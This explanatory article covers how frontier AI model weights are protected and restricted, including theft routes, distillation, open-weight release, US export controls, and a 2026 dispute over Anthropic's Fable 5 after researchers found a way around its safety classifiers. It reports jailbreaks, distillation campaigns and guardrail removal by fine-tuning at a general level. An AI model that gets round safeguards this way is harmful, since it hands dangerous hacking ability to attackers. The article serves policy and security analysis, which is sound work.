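# Voluntary corporate security controls and government restrictions on AI model weights

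## Model weights, voluntary controls and state controls

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Many frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, keep their weights on secured systems and sell access over the internet. They decide, largely by their own rules, how well to protect the weights and which customers may use the strongest models. Governments care about both decisions because a model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team can also find them for a criminal or a foreign army. Some officials and researchers want these decisions set by law. Others hope that good practice inside the companies will make such laws unnecessary, or at least allow them to be less strict.

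### What a stolen copy gives a thief

A model starts as an architecture, a plan for how numbers combine to turn an input into an output. Training sets many of those numbers, which are called weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024) singled out the weights for protection because they combine the expensive parts of a model: the data, the computing and the researchers' improvements. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An outsider would have to pay for the data, computing and research again to reproduce the weights without stealing them. A thief needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Needing the architecture does little to stop a thief, because an engineer can memorise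 it and a thief might work it out from the weights.

Most of a developer's safeguards don't apply to a copy of the weights that someone else holds. The developer can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts only when customers use the model through its own service. The copied model is still trained to refuse certain requests, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. The developer also can't recall the copy.

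In 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Defenders have some advantages. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a bulk transfer is easier to notice, and most work with a model does not require reading the full weights directly.

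### Theft, misuse of a hosted service, and publication

An attacker who misuses a hosted service is a customer, or poses as one, and the weights never leave the developer's machines. Some attackers jailbreak the model by wording requests so that it answers what its developer trained it to refuse. Others use distillation, training their own model on its outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of opening more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. By September, three US agencies had accused six China-based firms of similar campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

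A developer can respond to this kind of misuse while it is happening by closing the accounts, tightening the filters or withdrawing the model. But it cannot recall a rival model already trained on the outputs, so distillation has some of the permanence of weight theft, although it produces only an approximate copy.

Known thefts of model weights are far rarer than reports of distillation, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from autumn 2026. The story covers letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked them for data on every known attempt to access their weights illegally and for an account of their defences.

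Other developers deliberately publish their weights for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight. Open source in the usual sense also includes the code and the training data, which many "open" AI releases leave out. RAND notes that guarding the remaining copies is pointless after publication, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as international and irreversible. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence forbade military use, but according to Özcan and colleagues, the Chinese military allegedly used its models anyway.

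In July 2026, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, urged the US government not to curb open models, arguing that openness makes advanced AI more accessible and adaptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to join them because he disagreed with their claim that open-weight models make it easier to develop safeguards. He also considers these models risky because it is difficult to apply guardrails to them and monitor their use. But Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that he also opposes a ban and wants mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models.

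Any proposal to replace private controls with public ones has to distinguish between theft of weights, misuse of a hosted model, and publication of weights. A developer could make its weights impossible to steal and still run a service that users jailbreak every week. A developer that publishes its weights can no longer protect them from theft.

### Voluntary controls, state controls and the ladder between them

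A voluntary control is a security or access practice that a firm adopts, for any reason, without a legal duty. A firm that tightens its security because it fears regulation is still acting voluntarily, as long as the state cannot punish it for loosening that security again. A state control is a legally binding requirement or prohibition, such as a licence, an inspection or an export ban.

Some arrangements fall between voluntary and state controls. For example, developers can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the code is meant to help them comply with the AI Act, which binds them either way.

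State controls differ greatly in how far they intrude on a firm's decisions, premises, staff and customers, and they can be ranked from least to most intrusive.

| Rung | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer must publish an account of how it protects its weights. |
| Incident reporting | The developer must tell an agency when someone breaks in or tries to. |
| Inspection | Officials visit the premises and test the defences themselves. |
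| Staff vetting | The government checks the background of everyone who can reach the weights. |
| Licensing | The developer needs a permit for each release or each customer. |
| Government custody | The state holds the weights and decides who may run the model. |

The United States has precedents for most of these. President Biden's executive order of 2023 imposed reporting requirements on developers of advanced models, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon; in his letters, Khanna asks AI companies to provide much the same information voluntarily. The health department audits how hospitals and insurers protect patient records. Contractors that handle classified information need government clearance for the staff who see it. Licensing has already been applied to AI models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to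 Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes the order of June 2026 that forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models without a Commerce Department licence.

The order of the rungs is rough, because officials who grant licences within a day may burden a firm less than inspectors who arrive every month. The rungs are also cumulative. A government that licenses releases will usually want incident reports and inspections too, because it needs some basis for granting the licence.

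### The strong claim and the weak claim

People who say that voluntary controls reduce the need for state controls may mean one of two things, and the evidence bears on them differently.

The strong claim is that good private controls make state controls unnecessary. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study, sets out a respectable case for this claim before criticising it. The argument is that developers already want to protect their expensive property, their reputations suffer if they fail, and the leading companies have the money and expertise to protect it without government help. Several have also promised, in published frameworks, to strengthen security as their models grow more capable.

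A developer bears only part of the damage when its model is stolen. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model and uses it against power stations, the stations' customers bear much of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes more generally that developers currently bear only some of the potential losses from the risks they create. A company that weighs security spending against its own expected losses will therefore spend too little, even if its managers are competent and honest. Mitch and colleagues add that competition discourages such spending, since a firm that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not. Someone who accepts the strong claim has to believe either that the harm to outsiders is small or that concern for reputation leads companies to spend enough anyway.

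The weak claim is that good private controls let the state use a lower rung of the ladder. For example, a government that trusts a developer's checks on its customers might ask for incident reports and let the developer choose its customers. Most objections to the strong claim don't apply to the weak one, because it still gives the state a role. Its supporters sometimes overlook that officials cannot justify relaxing a rule by pointing to private controls they know nothing about. The state must be able to see those controls, and a prudent state would also check them. In practice, anyone who uses the weak claim to argue against the upper rungs is therefore also arguing for the lower ones.

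In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, one of them on weight security. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force, so the best-known voluntary scheme in AI did not rest on the strong claim.

### Four tests

What would show that voluntary controls are good enough? Four kinds of evidence matter.

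In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point for each one that a company's own public documents showed it had met. Three indicators covered weight security: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The average score was 53% across all commitments but only 17% on weight security, or about eight of a possible 48 points. Eleven companies scored zero on weight security.

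Those poor figures measure disclosure, and a company may guard its weights well without saying so. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can be a sensible security choice. They also note that some signatories largely do not develop models, so the commitment suited them poorly. The result is still a problem for the strong claim, because people who have to rely on private controls need some reason to trust them. For the weak claim, it mostly shows a lack of public reporting, which Wang and colleagues propose to remedy by having each company report within about six months on what it did to meet each commitment.

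A firm can have every recommended security practice on paper and still lose its weights to a capable attacker. The best evidence of actual security would come from outsiders who try to break in and from a reliable record of breaches. Official oversight does not guarantee good evidence either. Mitch and colleagues recount that in 2024 the US health department's inspector general found the department's audits of health-record security too narrow to assess how well the records were protected.

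It takes longer to judge whether voluntary controls survive commercial pressure. A control that costs a company nothing is little evidence of what the company will do when keeping it is expensive. Stronger evidence comes from cases in which a company delays a product or turns customers away to keep a control in place. Anthropic did something similar when it held its Mythos model back from wide release because of the model's hacking ability, as described in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). By contrast, Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of 2025 without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework. A single act of restraint is weak evidence that a company will show restraint again, particularly if a rival has since caught up.

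Voluntary controls also may not cover the least careful firm. If several companies have models of similar capability, an attacker needs only one of them to be careless, so a high average standard across the industry offers little protection. The attacker doesn't need a security lapse at all if one company publishes weights that another judges too dangerous to release. Moonshot, a Chinese company outside the White House commitments, released an open-weight model in 2026 that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. American firms already build on such models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb and DoorDash among the users, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found much of this use hard to track.

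Coverage is probably the hardest test for the strong claim, but many state controls have gaps in coverage too. An American licence requirement for an American company does not bind Moonshot, and stricter rules for careful domestic firms may have no effect on a careless foreign one. A fair comparison is between voluntary controls and the state controls that a government could actually enforce, including the gaps in their coverage.

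### Why performance is so hard to judge

The small number of known weight thefts has several possible explanations. Developers' defences may have worked, serious attackers may not have tried, or attackers may have succeeded without anyone noticing. Companies that detect an intrusion also have reasons to keep quiet about it, as do intelligence services that carry one out.

Mitch and colleagues compared US security regimes, some of them decades old, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They learned a good deal about what makes firms comply, including that regimes with weak verification or weak enforcement tended to have more gaps in adoption. But they could not determine which regimes produce the best security, because too little public data exists on how well the regulated firms performed. The record of those industries is therefore much better evidence about whether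 firms adopt and keep controls than about whether the controls stop a determined attacker.

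## How governments restrict model weights and access to models

The United States has restricted AI models mainly through export control, which Congress designed for goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Export control is a form of licensing, so it is one of the stricter forms of state control. The Commerce Department first applied it to model weights in January 2025 and gave up enforcing that rule four months later. In June 2026 the department used the same law to cut off access to two Anthropic models, ten days after President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of new models.

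### How an export control works

Officials first have to identify a controlled item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled commodities, software and technologies, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). "Technology" here means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item, such as the blueprints for a machine tool.

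There also has to be an export, such as shipping a crate or emailing a file abroad. The rules extend to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a foreign country. They also cover some events inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is an Indian citizen, the law treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign for this purpose. AI developers employ many engineers who do count as foreign, so a control on a model can prevent some of a company's own staff from doing their work.

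Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. If one is needed, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments before deciding. Depending on the kind of case, BIS's policy may be to judge each application on its merits or to presume denial. Exporting without a required licence can bring civil and criminal penalties.

BIS usually creates a licence requirement by publishing a rule. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for a specific export. These letters take effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish them. In April 2025, BIS used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chips to China without a licence, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The only public record of the letter was Nvidia's securities filing, according to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review.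 BIS reversed its position in summer 2025, again without publishing a document.

The export regulations generally don't apply to published technology, meaning technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. A developer might therefore need a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil but not to post them online for anyone to download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

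### The abandoned control on closed weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule is known mostly for its controls on chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, the first export control on model weights. This entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since restricting such a model would have achieved little when a more powerful one was already openly available.

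Developers needed a licence to export the covered weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would presume denial outside a short list of allied countries. Weights trained abroad also came under American jurisdiction if the company had used a facility built around US-origin AI chips.

A threshold based on training computing lets a developer work out whether a model is covered before anyone has tested it. But computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a rival that distils a large model may get much of its ability with far less computing. The rule also controlled only weights, so it did not stop a developer from keeping its weights in the United States and selling access to customers abroad.

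In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, through a press release and an instruction not to enforce it. A July 2026 National Law Review article found that no official notice had ever amended or removed the text, so ECCN 4E091 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced. Two months earlier, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, had concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. Under the article's interpretation, Commerce could start enforcing the control again without notice or public comment.

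The Commerce Department sent a draft replacement rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. In its regulatory plan, the department then promised a new rule by the end of September that would formally rescind the old framework and take effect without prior public comment. The department also acknowledged in the plan that the old rule had never been rescinded. In the summer of 2026, a developer's weights were therefore under export control on paper but not in practice, and that could change the day a new rule appeared.

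### Testing before release

The government had also been testing models under agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreements let government researchers examine new models before and after release, but gave them no power to block a release.

Officials began to want more than this in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. An early draft of an executive order would have made review before release mandatory, and a later one asked for 90 days of access to each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump abandoned the 90-day draft and signed a milder version,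 Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

The order directed the National Security Agency (NSA), with other agencies, to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The agencies had 60 days to set the criteria, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). Under section 3, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

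Developers who opt in also let the agencies help choose the trusted partners who get a model early. Companies previously chose these partners themselves through their access programmes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that officials could use this power against companies they had quarrelled with. The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software and AI companies, welcomed the order's voluntary, phased approach.

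Londoño probably had Anthropic in mind. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label. A court had blocked parts of the government's action in March.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would usually gain only something harmless.

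Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials of the release several times beforehand and they had not objected. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials developed new doubts about the model's safeguards after it was released. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration to report that his company's researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Jassy apparently called at the administration's request. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

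White House officials asked the NSA to help review the problem. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the agency confirmed that someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says that at one o'clock they gave it 90 minutes to take down both models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, and users had lost access to Fable by about ten o'clock.

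Bloomberg News, which saw a copy of the letter, quotes its central demand that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no factual basis for the restriction.

He did give two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in an article for Mondaq (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS send a letter requiring a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

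The order restricted only foreigners' access, but within hours Anthropic had shut the models down for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company did this because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Many people also use models indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a firm's internal tools may send requests to a model on behalf of staff who never log in to it.

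### Why the government acted, and whether it needed to

David Sacks, a Trump adviser, gave the fullest statement of the government's case. He wrote on 13 June that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the barrier between a consumer product and the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of having itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that it could therefore hardly call a way to reach Mythos minor. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging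 them for hours".

There may have been a further reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would fit the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence better than the Amazon report does. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass. Nobody has publicly identified the group or explained how it would have gained access.

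Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order. It complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company had seen the technique find a few minor software flaws that were already known. The statement also says that before the launch, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

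Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable had given Amazon's researchers help that other models could not. Several weaker models, including one of OpenAI's and a Chinese open-weight model, could find the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same.

These results are Anthropic's own, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response did not match the report's contents. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

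The two sides were partly answering different questions. Tech Policy Press distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, based on whether a model lets an adversary do more than existing tools allow, from a capability-based approach, under which having a sensitive ability is enough to justify control. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a good answer only under the first approach, and even there it applies only to what the Amazon researchers demonstrated. The NSA was reportedly willing to go further and say that the guardrails could be removed. If it was right, the harmless results in the report would be a poor guide to what a more determined user could extract. The agency has not published its reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had found something new or was restating the common view that no safeguard is perfect.

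Capability-based control is also hard to apply evenly, because most frontier models have some ability that an official could call sensitive. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pass the bar that Mythos had set, which suggests a threshold, but Commerce has never published one. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked the department in a letter of 18 June whether it had tested all models against the same standard, and whether open-weight models already had the ability that worried it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

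### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick loosened the order in two steps. A second letter, on 26 June, removed the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to Anthropic's foreign employees and to approved organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

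He withdrew the licence requirements for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained an improved classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is awkward for the government because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. It does not prove that the order was baseless, since strong safeguards can still have a gap.

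Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments recorded in Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company announced more specific promises the same day. It would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also assign staff to help officials with testing, provide computing power for their research, and share what it learned about serious jailbreaks.

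Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is the same as the incremental-risk approach. If Commerce had been using that scale on 12 June and had accepted Anthropic's tests, the Amazon finding would have scored low.

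The outcome gives some support to the weak claim that good private controls let the state impose lighter restrictions. Anthropic improved a safeguard, a government body tested it, and officials moved from a worldwide licence requirement to reporting and early testing. But officials had started with the licence requirement, even though the company had already submitted its safeguards to government testers, and it is hard to know how much the new classifier contributed to the later relaxation. Eighteen days of complaints from customers, allies and security experts may have mattered as much. President Macron of France told Trump at a summit lunch that if America could switch off the models overnight, it would damage both the economies built on them and the companies selling them.

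Some effects of the legal restriction continued after it ended. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations and continued to coordinate with the government before offering it to others. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, whose detailed terms are not public. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

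### The August framework: voluntary review or licensing?

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a short list of partners at the government's request. It shared the list with officials and called the arrangement a short-term step. Three weeks later, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report relied on two unnamed people. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for private releases.

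The administration finished its framework for reviewing new models in August and kept it secret. Most of what is known comes from three people who spoke to Axios, and The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarises their account. The review covers closed models with dangerous capabilities and exempts open ones. Officials test each model in a secure environment for 30 days, during which the developer's employees can make only limited use of it. Participation remains voluntary. The White House had not released the document by 10 September, according to CBS News, or by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

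If the leaked account is right, the review exempts open-weight models, whose release cannot be undone. The exemption has a practical basis, since foreign developers of open models have little reason to submit them to the NSA. But an American developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, which is riskier than keeping them private if the model is dangerous.

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration argues that the executive order expressly rules out licensing. The order's legal terms support the administration, because a developer can decline the review without breaking any rule and needs no permit to release its model.

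That developer might then face export controls. The June letter showed that Commerce could take a commercial product off the market within a day. An analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer for Mondaq (2026) describes the review as voluntary but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. In June, one official likewise told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Other officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, although the order asked only for voluntary help.

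The arrangement is not quite licensing either, and in one respect it is worse for companies. A licensing law would tell them which products need a licence, set a deadline for the decision and usually let them challenge a refusal. The August framework may do some of this, but nobody outside can check. Anthropic had shown the government its safeguards before launch and still received the letter, so cooperating does not give a company much certainty. A company in that position has the burden of licensing without the main benefit, which is knowing that it may keep selling an approved product.

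De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that review before release is reasonable but objects to the secrecy. She notes that the government has long published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that bring a product under export controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by naming the abilities that trigger a review. One objection is that hacking ability is harder to measure than key length, and a developer that knows the test may train its model to score just below the threshold. But even a rough public threshold would let a company know whether the review applied to it.

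Secrecy also makes it harder to judge from the framework whether voluntary controls work. If every leading developer submits its models and none causes serious harm, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the companies' safeguards were good, the reviewers caught the problems, or the threat of another letter kept the companies careful.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The June letter depends on a legal claim that Commerce had not made before. When a customer uses Fable 5, they send a request to Anthropic's computers and receive an answer, but the weights stay on those computers. Under the usual reading of export law, nothing that BIS controls has gone abroad.

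BIS itself took that view for years. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau treated remote use of software as not an export, as long as the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the firm wrote. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. This suggests that Congress also thinks the bureau lacks that power now, though legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

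The letter has other weak points. Commerce treated the model itself as a controlled technology, whereas the 2025 rule had covered only weights. It also did not identify the item that the model is supposedly needed to develop, produce or use. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians, Britons and Russians. The four House members also asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 law requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

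The government's best reply probably starts with the model's outputs. Export controls are meant to keep things like working code that breaks into a computer from hostile services, and the harm to the victim is much the same whether the attacker downloaded the tool or had a remote model write it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give a factual basis for fearing foreign military use, and suggests a narrower reading in which BIS was trying to control dangerous outputs rather than AI models in general. That reading is easier to defend but harder to reconcile with the letter, which required a licence for any use by any foreigner, including harmless uses such as help with an essay.

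Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeds the government's statutory authority. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies, so this argument is more promising than a claim that the department weighed the evidence badly. The court may dismiss the case as moot because the directive was withdrawn on 30 June, but Legion can respond that Lutnick expressly kept the option of issuing such a directive again.

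Whether hosted access to a model counts as an export largely determines whether developers or the government control who can use it. If it is not an export, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control the transfer of weights abroad but not who uses a model over the internet, and developers decide who gets access until Congress acts. If it is an export, the Commerce Department can restrict almost any hosted model by letter, and developers can set their own access rules only as long as the department allows it.

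### Are model weights protected speech?

Restricting the publication of weights raises a constitutional problem that restricting hosted access mostly does not. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially skeptical of prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. If weights are speech, a law requiring developers to get a licence before posting them online would be open to challenge as a prior restraint.

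The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and no final decision followed. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third accepted that code is speech but gave the government more room to regulate what the code does when a computer runs it.

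These cases are a poor fit for weights, because no person wrote the weights and nobody can read an idea from several hundred billion numbers as a programmer reads source code. The *Corley* court's concern with function also seems to apply more strongly to weights, since people download them mainly to run them. The argument for treating weights as speech is that researchers exchange them to study and build on each other's work, and that a developer makes many choices about what its model will express. A court could accept that argument and still uphold a narrow restriction on a model with proven dangerous abilities.

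Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but proposes that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected and decide quickly, and can hold the film back only briefly before a court rules.

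A licensing law for open weights could meet those conditions if it included a published threshold, a deadline for officials and quick judicial review. The methods used in June 2026 could not meet them, and Commerce would find it very hard to defend sending a developer about to publish its weights an unpublished letter with no stated reasons and no end date.

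## How AI developers protect weights and limit access

Export controls and pre-release reviews govern who may receive or use a model, but developers decide how many copies of the weights to keep, which employees can access them and how to protect them from theft. Some developers have published policies on when they will strengthen these defences, and some offer their strongest models only to customers they have vetted.

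### From the training cluster to the customer

A developer trains a model's weights on one cluster of computers, lets its researchers study and adjust the model, runs it for its own staff, and copies it to the machines that serve customers. Sometimes another organisation also runs a copy on its own premises. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights during this process, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. A strong defence against one of them may do nothing about the others. A thief can also steal a forgotten copy on a test server, however well the developer guards the main one.

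The simplest defence is to make fewer copies of the weights. RAND advises developers to keep them on a limited number of monitored servers and off employees' own devices. In mid-2025, researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, a conference talk by Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group on AI security.

Encryption protects weights in storage or in transit, because a thief who steals them without the key cannot use them. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and an attacker who has taken over the machine could then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip has its own identity and keys, and it first proves to the system holding the weights that it is genuine and running approved software. It then receives the encrypted weights, decrypts them in memory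 that the rest of the machine cannot read, and encrypts anything it sends out.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the next step for weight security, though it was not ready for everyday use. It still had gaps two years later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of the protection, and that chip makers do not claim to stop physical attacks. An attacker might also leak data by combining operations that are each approved. New hardware features take years to develop, so developers that want them have to press chip makers early.

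Since most research does not involve reading the weights directly, a developer can give its researchers software that runs experiments without letting anyone copy the weights. It can require a second person's approval for the few tasks that need direct access. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to end standing access to its weights. An employee who needed them would give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security key and get approval for temporary access. Anthropic also planned to require a second person to review changes to its production code, since an engineer who can alter that code may be able to reach the weights indirectly. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number was reduced to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

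Another defence is to cap the rate at which data can leave the system, which slows theft because model weights are large files. Copying out a one-terabyte model would take about twelve days at one megabyte per second, and more than three years at ten kilobytes per second. If the cap is built into the hardware, an intruder who controls the software cannot lift it. A model's text output is tiny by comparison, but a service with millions of customers sends out a lot of it. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some called it incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others said it would not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

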